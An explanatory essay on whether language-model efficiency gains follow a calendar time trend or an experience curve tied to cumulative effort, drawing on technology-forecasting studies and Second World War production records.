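# Do Language Models Improve With Time or With Cumulative Effort? Capability Density, Experience Curves and the Arrival of Frontier AI on Consumer Hardware

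## Time trends, experience curves and why they are hard to tell apart

Large language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time, have improved quickly since about 2020. Developers have built larger models and have also learned to get more out of a model of a given size. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the number of parameters a model needs to reach a given test score halves about every 3.3 months. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size. *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* (Tsinghua University) gives 3.5 months for the later journal version, which covers 51 models and the period from February 2023 to April 2025. At that rate, a score that takes 100 billion parameters today would take about 9 billion in a year and under 1 billion in two.

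The estimate depends only on the date, not on budgets, output or headcount. An older tradition in the study of technology ties improvement to cumulative production. If that tradition is right about language models, the halving will continue only as long as the industry keeps expanding at its recent pace. A steady trend in the data does little to show which account is right, because both give the same numbers when expansion is steady.

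### Parameters, compute and benchmarks

A language model processes text as tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. It uses its parameters in a series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for each possible next token. Engineers count this arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The total is generally called "compute".

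Training is the process that sets the parameters. The model works through a very large body of text, predicting each next token, and an algorithm repeatedly shifts every parameter a little in the direction that would have made the predictions better. Xiao and colleagues use a common approximation for the arithmetic involved:

compute = 6 · N · D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 4.2 × 10²² FLOP.

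Inference is the use of the finished model. It involves no corrections to the parameters, so each token takes about two operations per parameter. Halving the parameters halves both the arithmetic per token and the memory the model occupies. Claims about parameter counts therefore matter to anyone who hopes to run a strong model on a laptop or phone. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, so their arithmetic depends less directly on their size.

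A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. Xiao and colleagues used five, including MMLU, which tests academic knowledge, and HumanEval, which tests programming. The discussion below uses the number of parameters needed to reach a fixed score in place of the unit cost used in studies of factories. Fixing the score is important because a language model of 2026 is a different product from one of 2023, and McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, warn that an extrapolated cost curve may hold only while the product faces fixed performance criteria. The drawback is that each result applies only to the chosen test. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), for instance, found no measurable gain per parameter over time in the recall of facts.

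### The two formulas

A time trend has cost falling by a constant percentage each year:

cost = B · exp(−m · t)

In this formula, t is time in years, B is the cost at the start and m is the rate of decline. It gives a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic cost axis. Economists of technology often call it the generalised form of Moore's law, after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) points out that the formula implies inexorable progress that depends on time "rather than controllable factors such as research and development".

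An experience curve replaces the date with cumulative production, meaning everything made so far:

cost = A · (cumulative production)^(−w)

Theodore Wright proposed the experience curve in 1936 after studying aeroplane manufacture, and many authors call it Wright's law. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies cost by 2^(−w). The percentage fall per doubling is the learning rate, which *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) writes as 1 − 2^(−w). (In machine learning, "learning rate" refers to an unrelated training setting.) Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated w at 0.38 for solar modules and 0.13 for primary magnesium, which correspond to learning rates of about 23% and 9%.

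Cumulative production is usually thought to matter because of learning by doing. A firm that has made more units has had more chances to notice waste and fix it. McNerney and colleagues mention another possibility, that cumulative production indicates how much profit a technology can make, and the prospect of profit draws in the effort that improves it. Nagy and colleagues likewise treat cumulative production as a proxy for the effort invested. The effort explanation seems more natural for language models. A company's ten-billionth chatbot reply probably teaches its engineers very little, but the revenue from ten billion replies pays for a good deal of research.

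### Sahal's result

In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that the two formulas can be the same formula. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, starting from some amount z₀:

cumulative production = z₀ · exp(g · t)

Solve for time, which gives t = (1/g) · ln(cumulative production / z₀), and put that into the time trend:

cost = B · exp(−(m/g) · ln(cumulative production / z₀)) = B · (cumulative production / z₀)^(−m/g)

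This is an experience curve with exponent w = m/g. Conversely, an experience curve combined with exponential growth in production gives a time trend with m = w · g.

The condition often holds. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every technology they examined. In their hindcasts (forecasts made from past data only and then scored against what followed), the two laws were nearly equal in accuracy. Estimates from Lafond and colleagues illustrate the identity. Solar module prices fell at a rate of 0.121 a year while cumulative production grew at 0.318. The ratio is 0.38, the same as the w they estimated directly. The match is poor for wind turbines, whose cumulative production grew very unevenly from year to year. Their ratio is about 0.11 and the direct estimate is 0.07.

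If a hypothetical product's cost falls 20% a year while its cumulative production grows 40% a year, then m = −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.223 and g = ln 1.4 ≈ 0.336, so w ≈ 0.66 and the learning rate is about 37%. It is equally correct to say that cost has so far fallen 20% a year or that it has fallen about 37% with each doubling of cumulative production.

If the growth of cumulative production then drops to 10% a year, the time trend still predicts that cost will fall 20% a year, while the experience curve predicts a fall of about 6%, because 1.1^(−0.66) ≈ 0.94. After five years, a product that cost $100 at the time of the slowdown costs $33 on the time trend and $73 on the experience curve. A forecaster could not have determined from the earlier data which figure to believe, however long or clean the series.

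### Why ordinary data rarely help

So only a change in the growth of production can separate the two models. Noise does not alter this. Lafond and colleagues derived the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, made from n past yearly changes, on the assumption that the experience curve is true and that future production is known:

error = σ² · [τ + (τ²/n) · r_future² / (s² + r_past²)]

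σ² is the variance of the yearly shocks to the logarithm of cost. The r terms are the average growth rates of cumulative production after and before the forecast date, and s² is the variance of the past growth rates. The standalone τ is the accumulated effect of future shocks, which no method can avoid, and the rest of the bracket is the error added by not knowing w exactly. If growth is perfectly steady, s² is zero, the two r terms are equal, and the expression reduces to σ² · (τ + τ²/n), the error of the time trend. An uneven production history makes s² larger and the estimate of w more precise, which reduces the error of the experience-curve forecast.

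Time trends and experience curves are usually hard to tell apart because cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out swings in annual production. Lafond and colleagues show that the variance of growth in cumulative production is approximately the variance of growth in annual production multiplied by tanh(g/2), where g is the average yearly logarithmic growth of production. At 40% growth a year, that factor is about one sixth. For primary magnesium, the standard deviation of yearly logarithmic growth was 0.63 for annual output but only 0.21 for cumulative output.

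The smoothing also delays the evidence that would distinguish the two models when production slows. In the invented example, steady growth of 40% means that all earlier output adds up to 2.5 times the current year's. If the growth of *annual* output suddenly falls to 10%, cumulative production still grows 31% in the first year afterwards and 19% in the fifth. The experience curve then implies a cost reduction of about 17% in the first year and 11% in the fifth, against 20% a year on the time trend. The first-year gap of three percentage points is easily lost in ordinary price data, so it takes several years to tell the models apart.

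A fall in cost can also cause production to grow. Suppose cost falls 20% a year regardless of how much is produced, and buyers purchase about 1.5% more for each 1% fall in price. Sales then grow about 40% a year. Plotting cost against cumulative production will show an experience curve with w ≈ 0.66 and a learning rate of 37%, even though production did nothing to lower cost. In general, a demand elasticity of ε (the percentage rise in purchases for each 1% fall in price) produces a spurious exponent of 1/ε. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge this reverse causality but set it aside to develop their method.

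Two studies provide evidence for the time trend. Funk and Magee noted in 2015 that technologies can improve significantly while production experience barely grows. Magee and colleagues found in 2016 that costs kept falling exponentially in fields where experience, measured by annual patents, did not grow exponentially. Cases like these can help tell the two explanations apart, but patents are an odd measure of experience, and a different measure might have given a different result.

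The best test is a change in production caused by something unrelated to the product's falling cost, such as a war or a sudden change in government policy. A slowdown caused by the technology's own disappointing progress would not distinguish an experience curve from a time trend, because slow improvement can also weaken demand under a time trend.

The two formulas often agree, and Lafond and colleagues point out that for a business-as-usual forecast the time trend is just as good and more convenient, because it does not require a second forecast of production. The choice matters when a government wants to know whether subsidies will make something cheaper, or an investor wants to know what happens to AI if spending falls. The time trend gives the same forecast whatever happens to subsidies or spending. The experience curve can predict a difference, but its prediction is useful only if production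 really does drive cost.

### What could count as production for language models

An experience curve for aeroplanes can use the number of aeroplanes built, but language models have no obvious unit of output. Fitting a curve for them requires a proxy, and at least three are available.

Tokens served are the closest equivalent to factory output. Pichai (2026) reported in *I/O 2026* that Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024, roughly 480 trillion a year later and over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. Growth was about 50-fold in the first of those years and nearly 7-fold in the next. Most industries never see growth change this much. Such fast growth also nearly removes the smoothing problem, because most of the tokens Google has ever processed are recent. However, The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that the count mostly reflects computing effort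 and grows faster than actual use. The figures also cover only one company.

Research compute is a measure of investment. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, count what a developer uses for training runs and experiments and leave inference out. That is a large category: according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, from a research group that tracks the industry, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Whitfill and colleagues borrow a standard equation from the economics of ideas:

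dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of algorithms, expressed as a multiplier on training compute. E is experimental compute, β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ is the return to adding compute. The equation is closely related to Wright's, although it looks different. When λ is 1, integrating the equation makes A proportional to cumulative experimental compute raised to the power 1/β, which is an experience curve with compute in place of aeroplanes. In this model, halving the growth rate of research compute also halves the growth rate of the capability being studied.

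Research effort is the third candidate, and until recently it could be approximated by counting researchers. Whitfill and colleagues sketch a version of their model that includes human labour, and note that its results match those of the compute-only version if labour and compute grow at similar rates. Sahal's problem therefore also affects the choice of proxy, because two inputs that rise together are as hard to separate as production and time.

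In 2026 the inputs stopped rising together. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, whereas before June total agent runtime had been below the human total. If an agent's workday counts as much as a person's, which is generous, effort per researcher more than doubled over the summer. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month. OpenAI does not expect research to speed up in proportion, because compute and the tasks that agents cannot do become the bottlenecks.

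Sahal's formula shows how much the exponent of an experience curve depends on the chosen stand-in for cumulative effort. If the required parameters halve every 3.5 months, m ≈ 2.38 a year. Dividing m by the growth rate of each stand-in gives the exponent the curve would need. The growth rates for compute come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The growth rates and the parameter estimate do not cover exactly the same periods, so the resulting exponents are illustrations.

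| Stand-in for production | Growth per year | Implied w | Implied learning rate | Source of growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's monthly tokens, May 2024 to May 2025 | 50-fold | 0.61 | 34% | Pichai |
| Google's monthly tokens, May 2025 to May 2026 | 6.7-fold | 1.25 | 58% | Pichai |
| Compute used to train frontier models (the most capable of their time), since 2020 | 5-fold | 1.48 | 64% | Epoch AI |
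| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 2.59 | 83% | Epoch AI |

The spread in learning rates matters because the stand-ins for cumulative effort imply different futures. Sales of AI computing power grew about 6-fold in 2023 and have grown 2.5-fold a year since, so an experience curve based on chips implies that progress would slow to about half its 2023 pace. A curve based on Google's tokens implies a similar slowdown, but later. Training compute has grown a steady 5-fold a year since 2020, so a curve based on it is indistinguishable from a time trend. Research effort, including that of agents, points to an acceleration.

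Whatever language models do next, some measure of production will probably have moved in a way that fits an experience curve, and a defender of the curve can choose that measure afterwards. A fair test has to name its measure before looking at the results. If the test then fails, the curve, the measure or both could be wrong, and the test doesn't show which.

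## Sixty-two technologies: which model forecast costs better

Plastics, aluminium and memory chips have an obvious unit of output, so studies of them don't need a proxy for cumulative production. Nagy and colleagues used such products to compare six cost-forecasting formulas, including the time trend and the experience curve. Their database covers 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They included technologies that had at least ten years of unbroken cost and production data and a unit that kept the same function throughout. The series run from 10 to 39 years, with costs in inflation-adjusted dollars.

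The data vary in quality because Nagy and colleagues used all they could find that met those conditions. A transistor inside a modern chip performs very differently from one sold singly in the 1960s, but each counts as one unit. The researchers argue that such crude measurement only makes forecasting harder, so any regularity that still appears is more surprising.

The table gives the six formulas for the logarithm of unit cost. Here t is the date, q is the year's production, x is cumulative production including that year, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the data.

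| Model | Logarithm of unit cost | Idea |
|---|---|---|
| Time trend (Moore) | a·t + b | Cost falls with the calendar |
| Experience curve (Wright) | a·log x + b | Cost falls with everything made so far |
| Lagged experience curve | a·log(x − q) + b | As above, without the current year's output |
| Goddard | a·log q + b | Economies of scale: only the year's output matters |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | a·log q + c·log(x − q) + b | Scale and experience together |
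| Nordhaus | a·t + c·log x + b | Calendar and experience together |

### The hindcasts

Nagy and colleagues picked a past year, say 1975, and ignored all later data. They fitted each formula to the earlier data by least squares, forecast the cost in every later year of the series, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Then they moved forward a year and repeated the process. The score was the logarithm of the actual cost minus the logarithm of the forecast. On this scale, forecasting double the actual cost is as large an error as forecasting half of it, and errors for a cheap chemical can be compared with errors for an expensive machine.

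The comparison favours the experience curve in one respect. The curve forecasts cost from cumulative production, and the hindcast uses the actual production figures, which a forecaster in 1975 would have had to guess.

Long-range forecasts miss by more than short-range ones, and a forecast that is too high for 1980 is usually too high for 1981 as well. A plain average of the errors would ignore both facts. Nagy and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to the square root of the absolute error:

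root error = (law's intercept + technology's adjustment) + (law's slope + technology's adjustment) × years ahead

They chose the square root because it made the errors grow almost linearly. The adjustments account for differences between products, and the model also allows for correlation between neighbouring errors. It uses 16 parameters to describe 37,745 errors, whereas fitting every product and law separately would have required 620.

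The experience curve forecast best, with the time trend close behind. Five of the six laws reached this stage, with intercepts between 0.16 and 0.19 and slopes between 0.024 and 0.028. The paper's headline figure, that the root error grows by about 2.5% a year, comes from these slopes. The 2.5% refers to the root error, not to cost. The logarithms are to base 10, so with an intercept of 0.175 and a slope of 0.025, a typical forecast misses the true cost by about 10% after one year, by a factor of 1.5 after ten and by a factor of 2.9 after twenty.

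Some of the differences between laws are statistically significant. Goddard's formula starts with a larger error than any other, which Nagy and colleagues take as a sign that cumulative production carries information that annual production lacks. But it is not much worse, so economies of scale probably also explain a good part of the cost reductions. As forecasts reach further ahead, the error of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's formula grows faster than that of either version of the experience curve. The time trend's error also grows faster than the experience curve's, but the difference is only borderline significant at the 5% level.

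Forecast error varies much more between products than between laws. The intercepts of the laws span 0.03, while the adjustments for individual technologies span 0.27. The slopes span 0.004 across laws and 0.033 across technologies. Ten years ahead, choosing the worst law instead of the best could raise the typical error from a factor of about 1.45 to at most 1.66. The spread in technology intercepts alone raises it from about 1.3 to 2.3. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

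### Why the model with both explanations failed

The Nordhaus formula combines the two rival explanations, time and cumulative production, and estimates from the data how much each contributes to changes in cost. It fitted past data well but produced large, erratic errors on data it had not seen, and Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

The good fit is unsurprising, because adding a variable to a least-squares fit can never make the fit to the same data worse. When production grows steadily, the fit also cannot separate the effect of time from the effect of cumulative production, because infinitely many combinations of the two fit equally well. Suppose a hypothetical product's cost falls 20% a year while its cumulative production grows 40% a year. A combined formula can fit that history with time alone, or with cumulative production alone at an exponent of 0.66. It can also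 fit it with an exponent of 2, meaning that each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 75%, together with a time effect that *raises* cost by 57% a year. These two large effects partly offset each other and leave the same 20% fall.

Noise in the data determines which pair of exponent and calendar effect fits best. If a jump in output coincides with two years of cheap raw materials, least squares will attribute the lower costs to output, making the exponent too large and shifting the calendar effect the other way to compensate. The mistake doesn't show in the forecasts as long as production keeps growing 40% a year. If growth in cumulative production slips to 25%, the time trend forecasts a 20% yearly fall in cost, the plain experience curve forecasts 14%, and the combined formula with the exponent of 2 forecasts no fall at all.

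The formula of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen also has two explanatory variables, and Nagy and colleagues attribute its poor long-range forecasts to the extra parameter. Lafond and colleagues kept to a single parameter for the same reason. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) reports a similar result for forecasts of the chance that a technological capability will advance in a given year. Adding twenty indicators about products to four predictors based on the history of the frontier made the forecasts worse at ranking likely advances above unlikely ones in most of the 19 test years. The larger model was also overconfident when it assigned high probabilities.

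Forecasts of language model progress have the same problem, probably in a worse form. The date, training compute, chip sales and research spending have all risen together since 2020, so a regression on three of them would fit the record very well, but its coefficients would mean very little. Plotting many models does not help much. The later version of the densing-law study has 51, but they all come from the same 26 months, when the industry's effort was rising with time. Such a formula can only really be tested on data from after the fit.

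### What the match between w and m/g tests

Nagy and colleagues also checked how closely the two models coincide in practice. For each technology they fitted three separate lines: cost against date for the rate of decline m, cumulative production against date for its growth rate g, and cost against cumulative production for the experience exponent w. Under Sahal's identity, w should equal m/g. On a plot of w against m/g, the points cluster tightly along the line of equality, even though some of the exponential fits are rather poor.

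The match is good evidence that production grew at a steady rate, but almost no evidence about learning. If cumulative production grew at an exactly constant rate, least squares would return w = m/g for any cost history, even one in which production had no influence on cost. The match fails only where production grew unevenly, as it did for wind turbines. Nagy and colleagues conclude that testing the laws against each other requires enough cases in which production does not grow exponentially, and that their database has too few.

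### A time trend as a random walk

There is more than one way to add noise to a time trend, and the choice changes the forecasts. Nagy and colleagues drew a straight line through the logarithms of past costs and forecast along the line. That treats every deviation as temporary: if this year's cost is well above the line, next year's forecast drops straight back to it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat deviations as permanent. In their version, a random walk with drift, each year's cost starts from wherever the last one ended:

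log cost this year = log cost last year − m + shock

In this model, a strike or shortage that raises cost by 10% raises the whole future path by 10%, until other shocks offset it. The best estimate of m is the average yearly change, which depends only on the first and last observations. The forecast extends that average from the latest cost. Farmer and Lafond found that this method predicted costs better on average than a fitted line, especially at short range.

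They started from 66 technologies and kept the 53 with a statistically significant rate of improvement. The 13 they dropped included crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity, whose costs had risen. Their error bands therefore describe technologies that turned out to improve, and a forecaster at the start of a new technology does not yet know whether it will. They did not remove sudden changes of trend from the 53 series, so the measured errors include the effect of those changes.

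The hindcasts each used six years of data, or five yearly changes, and looked up to twenty years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts. Long series generate far more forecasts than short ones, and by the paper's counting rule the price of American milk alone supplies about a fifth of the total. Farmer and Lafond checked that weighting every technology equally did not change the overall result.

The errors grew with the length of the forecast as the random walk predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they would be if yearly shocks were independent. Good years tend to follow good years, and once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this with a single correlation parameter shared by every technology, the predicted distribution of errors matched the observed one. In long-range forecasts, actual progress was slightly slower than predicted, though the bias was not significant up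 to eleven years ahead.

Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster are harder to forecast. A typical yearly shock, in natural logarithms, was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. Milk improved at 0.02 a year and had a typical shock of 0.02, while DNA sequencing improved at 0.84 a year and had a typical shock of 0.83. They knew of no reason to expect this pattern. They suggest that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations.

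### Error bands for an experience curve

Lafond and colleagues gave the experience curve the same treatment. They related each year's change in cost to that year's change in cumulative production:

change in log cost = −w · (change in log cumulative production) + shock

The researchers preferred to fit changes rather than levels, partly because fits to levels looked unreliable. About half of the technologies showed warning signs of spurious regression, in which two series can look related just because both have a trend. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that using changes does not solve this problem well, because their equation has no intercept and cumulative production grows so steadily.

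To make a forecast, they estimate w from past yearly changes and the typical shock from the scatter around the fit. They then start from the latest cost, assume a path for future cumulative production, and reduce cost by w times the growth in that production. The error formula given earlier sets the width of the forecast band, which they widen because shocks are correlated from year to year. Their average correlation parameter of 0.19 makes the band about 17% wider. The value of 0.63 that Farmer and Lafond needed for the time trend would make it 38% wider, so the choice of correlation parameter matters more than the choice between the two laws.

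On 51 technologies, the forecast errors of the time trend and the experience curve were usually in the same direction and of similar size. For solar modules, if cumulative production keeps growing at its past rate, the two central forecasts are almost identical. The experience curve has a slightly narrower band, with a typical yearly shock of 0.145 against 0.153 for the time trend.

The experience curve did a little better at the longest horizons, which agrees with the slightly steeper error growth that Nagy and colleagues found for the time trend. Lafond and colleagues put little weight on the result because few forecasts reach that far. Only seven of their 51 series, including milk, are long enough to test a twenty-year forecast made from six years of data. These hindcasts overstate the advantage, because they too gave the experience curve the true future production. Knowing future production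 exactly improved the forecasts only slightly, because production had been so easy to extrapolate. An earlier study by Alberth had found the experience curve far better, but it measured the forecast horizon in doublings of production rather than in years.

The fitted exponents are also a useful comparison for language models. Among the 13 of 51 products whose cumulative production grew by more than about 22% a year, the largest exponent is 0.91, for hard disk drives. Every product with an exponent above 1 had cumulative production growing by about 6% a year or less. Milk has an exponent of 2.6 because its cost fell 2% a year while its cumulative production grew by 0.7% a year, a rate at which one doubling takes about a century.

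Three of the four language-model exponents calculated earlier are higher than that of any fast-growing product in this set. The comparison is loose, because parameters per score is not a price. Still, an exponent as high as the 2.59 for AI chip sales is a reason to suspect that much of the improvement comes from something chip sales do not measure.

### How many years a time trend needs

With three yearly changes or fewer, the expected squared error of a time-trend forecast is infinite, because so few data points give a poor estimate of how noisy the technology is. The minimum is therefore four changes, or five years of data. The formula that allows for correlated shocks works reasonably well above about 15 changes and very well above 30. In the hindcasts, errors were still shrinking at 16 changes, the longest window that many of the series could support.

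The table shows a five-year forecast for a product as noisy as solar modules, with an estimated yearly shock of 0.15. It uses the formula without the correction for correlation, which would widen every band.

| Yearly changes on record | 95% band: true cost within this factor of the forecast |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2,900 |
| 3 | 11 |
| 4 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 2.7 |
| 16 | 2.3 |
| 33 | 2.1 |

The error band is usable once a series has eight changes. Beyond 16, additional changes narrow it only slightly, because future shocks account for most of the remaining width. About 15 years is a reasonable standard for a series whose error bands have to be estimated from its own data.

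No language-model series is nearly that long. The trend in frontier training compute goes back to 2020, which gives six yearly changes. The densing-law estimate uses 26 months of data, which gives two.

Researchers can measure language models every month, which gives them many more data points and a better estimate of the noise. It does little to improve the estimate of the trend, which in a random walk depends on the first and last observations and the time between them. Even if the size of the yearly shocks were known exactly, the band on a five-year forecast would be about 1.6 times as wide with 26 months of data as with 16 years. Uncertainty about the trend adds more to the width of the band than the accumulated shocks do once the forecast covers a longer period than the record, which for a 26-month record happens a little over two years out.

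Forecasters can estimate error bands for a short series from other technologies, as Farmer and Lafond did to make twenty-year forecasts from six years of data. This assumes that language models behave like the 53 technologies in the pool. Halving the required parameters every 3.5 months is a rate of about 2.4 a year in natural logs, nearly three times that of DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in the pool. If the relationship between the rate of improvement and its noise held that far outside the data, the typical yearly shock would be about 1.8, or roughly nine months of progress gained or lost in an ordinary year.

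## American factories in the Second World War: when output jumped for outside reasons

More years of data would narrow a forecast's error bands but would not show whether production lowers cost or falling cost raises production. American arms production between 1940 and 1945 is the best-documented case in which orders rose for reasons unrelated to price.

### How falling prices distort an experience curve

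Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, set out the problem with a small model by William Nordhaus, the economist whose combined formula did so badly in the hindcasts. It has one equation for cost and one for demand:

change in log cost = −a − w · (change in log cumulative production)

change in log output = d − ε · (change in log cost)

Here a is the yearly fall in cost that would happen whatever the factories made, and w is the true experience exponent. Demand grows at rate d for reasons unrelated to price, and ε is the elasticity of demand. If output and cumulative production grow at the same steady rate, an ordinary experience-curve fit, which ignores a, finds this exponent:

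fitted exponent = (a + w · d) / (d + a · ε)

If a and d are both 0.10 a year, w is 0.2 and ε is 1, the fitted exponent is 0.6, which implies a learning rate of 34%. The true learning rate is 13%. A government that relied on the fitted curve and paid to double cumulative production would get well under half the cost reduction it expected.

The feedback from price to sales does not bias the fitted exponent by itself. If a is zero, the exponent equals w however strongly buyers respond, because extra sales only move the product faster along the same curve. The error comes from a second cause of falling cost that the fit leaves out. Removing the feedback does not correct it, since with ε at zero in the same example, the fitted exponent rises to 1.2. A reliable estimate has to include a time trend, which requires cumulative production to grow unevenly. It also requires orders that don't respond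 to cost, because otherwise a chance fall in cost will raise output and be mistaken for learning. Wartime production met both conditions.

### What Wright measured

Theodore Wright's 1936 paper predates the war and could not meet either requirement. According to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, Wright, director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, plotted labour and other costs against each aeroplane's place in the production sequence, and the points fell on a straight line on logarithmic axes. Labour fell by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative output. The two production runs were short, at fewer than 150 aeroplanes (about seven doublings) and fewer than 40 (about five).

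According to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, Wright's hypothesis was about the cumulative average, the mean labour cost of every aeroplane built so far. At a 20% learning rate, the newest aeroplane in a long run takes about two thirds of the average hours, but both figures fall by the same percentage each time cumulative output doubles.

Wright thought that workers became more proficient and that fewer design changes interrupted them. He also thought that longer runs spread machine setup time over more aeroplanes, and that better tooling let less skilled people do the work. Mishina points out that this list closely matches Adam Smith's explanation of why a large pin factory outperforms a lone pin maker. Smith was writing about scale, so Wright's curve could reflect a high rate of output as much as accumulated practice. Thompson (2012) notes in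 *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve.

### Orders that ignored price

American defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942. Price was one of the criteria for placing contracts in 1940, but by March 1942 the War Production Board had cut the list to three: speed of delivery, keeping the best facilities free for the hardest jobs, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that in war "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Procurement then levelled off in 1943 and 1944 and fell in 1945, so the production record is uneven in a way that peacetime data are not.

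Ford began producing the M-20 armoured car in May 1943. Output peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by the next spring, but labour hours per car kept falling more or less continuously. If the high rate of output had caused the fall in hours, hours should have risen when output dropped.

Wartime orders were not entirely independent of price. A firm that cut its costs could hope for more orders, and the government may have preferred the cheaper of two similar aeroplanes. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer argue that neither effect was large, because most American manufacturers were already doing war work near full capacity and the government had little room to choose.

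### Splitting the cost decline

The researchers assembled three sets of records. Labour records give monthly hours per unit for 152 series, of which 124 are for aircraft (mostly at particular plants), 5 for ships and 23 for Ford products such as jeeps and tank engines. A formerly classified munitions handbook, which Greenwald found in the US National Archives, gives an early and a late unit cost for 523 products. Price indices for War Department contracts cover the department's branches from January 1942 to August 1945.

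Measuring cumulative production also requires a starting value, because factories had made trucks and guns before the war. American firms built about 60,000 aircraft before the war and about 300,000 during it, so the researchers credited each model with earlier experience equal to a fifth of its wartime output. For the P-61 Black Widow, of which 680 were built, they assumed 136 earlier aircraft. The later *Online Appendix for "Can stimulating demand drive costs down?"* (2021) puts earlier experience at about twice wartime output for trucks and a twentieth for landing vessels. On those figures, the war raised cumulative truck production by half and multiplied cumulative production of landing vessels by 21.

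They then fitted the cost equation above to monthly changes, adding a third term for the current month's output. Time, output and cumulative production were still correlated, at between 0.47 and 0.86, but less closely than in a well-known set of chemical-industry data, where every correlation is above 0.9. The table gives the main results, with monthly changes in logarithms multiplied by 100, so the smaller figures are close to percentages.

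| Data | Monthly fall in cost | Monthly growth of cumulative production | Learning rate | Share of the fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series | 6.6 | 20.1 | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost, 523 products | 0.8 | 7.4 | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, War Department branches | 0.8 | 3.5 | 7% | 54% |

The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), describes the split between time and cumulative production as "roughly similar proportions". Current output had a negligible effect once both were in the equation. In the hindcasts, annual output had done nearly as well as cumulative production, probably because the two usually rise together. They moved differently during the war, and cumulative production still helped explain costs.

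All three learning rates are below Wright's 20%. When the researchers fitted the labour data in levels without a time trend, as most older studies do, they got exactly 20%. Adding the trend and using monthly changes lowered the rate to 14%.

The split between time and experience is much less certain than the percentages imply. In the labour data, the preferred fit, to changes, gives a time trend of 2.2% a month, but a fit to levels gives 0.4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the contract data, neither the time trend nor the experience effect is clearly different from zero when both are included. If each branch has its own time trend, the experience effect in the contract data disappears, though the margin of error is wide enough to include the original estimate. The split also depends on the assumed amount of pre-war experience, but Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer conclude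 that no plausible change to that assumption would raise the time trend's share above about 70%.

These are averages over very different products. Prices rose in the Quartermaster branch, which bought clothing and other common goods that factories had made in bulk for years, and the researchers left it out of the main estimate. They advise checking a product's own history before expecting a stimulus to make it cheaper.

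### Flying Fortresses and Liberty ships

Research, new machinery and better management can all grow alongside output, so an effect of cumulative production is not necessarily an effect of practice. Two wartime products show how hard it is to separate these causes.

Boeing's Seattle plant built almost all of the company's B-17 bombers. Mishina reports that the five delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 direct labour hours each. By August 1944 the figure was 15,316, a fall of 89%. An ordinary experience curve with a learning rate of 28% fits this record well. But when Boeing cut production, hours per aircraft rose again, to 21,357 in December 1944, even though cumulative production kept growing. Mishina rejected cumulative production as the source of the savings. The plant was by then converting to the larger B-29, which may explain some of the increase, and Lafond, Greenwald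 and Farmer found that his result does not hold across their wider data.

The price the government paid for a B-17 fell by only 40%, from $242,200 to $144,824, partly because materials made up most of the cost and partly because the later aircraft were better. Across the wartime records, labour hours fell more than seven times as fast as unit costs, so a measure that counts only one input can make progress look much faster than it is.

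Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels of the war, are the classic case in this literature. American yards delivered 2,458 of them between December 1941 and December 1944. Labour hours per ship fell sharply, and in 1965 Leonard Rapping attributed the fall to learning by workers and organisations. His estimate did not fully account for the equipment that yards were adding at the same time. If a yard installs better cranes around the time it launches its fiftieth ship, hours per ship will drop as cumulative production rises, and in a regression without data on cranes the drop will look like an effect of experience. In 2001, Peter Thompson used better data on the yards' capital and found that most of the improvement in labour productivity came from the additional capital.

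Hours per ship also don't account for differences in quality, so a yard that saved time through careless welding would look like one that had learned. Unless the study measures defects too, some of the apparent learning may be a decline in quality.

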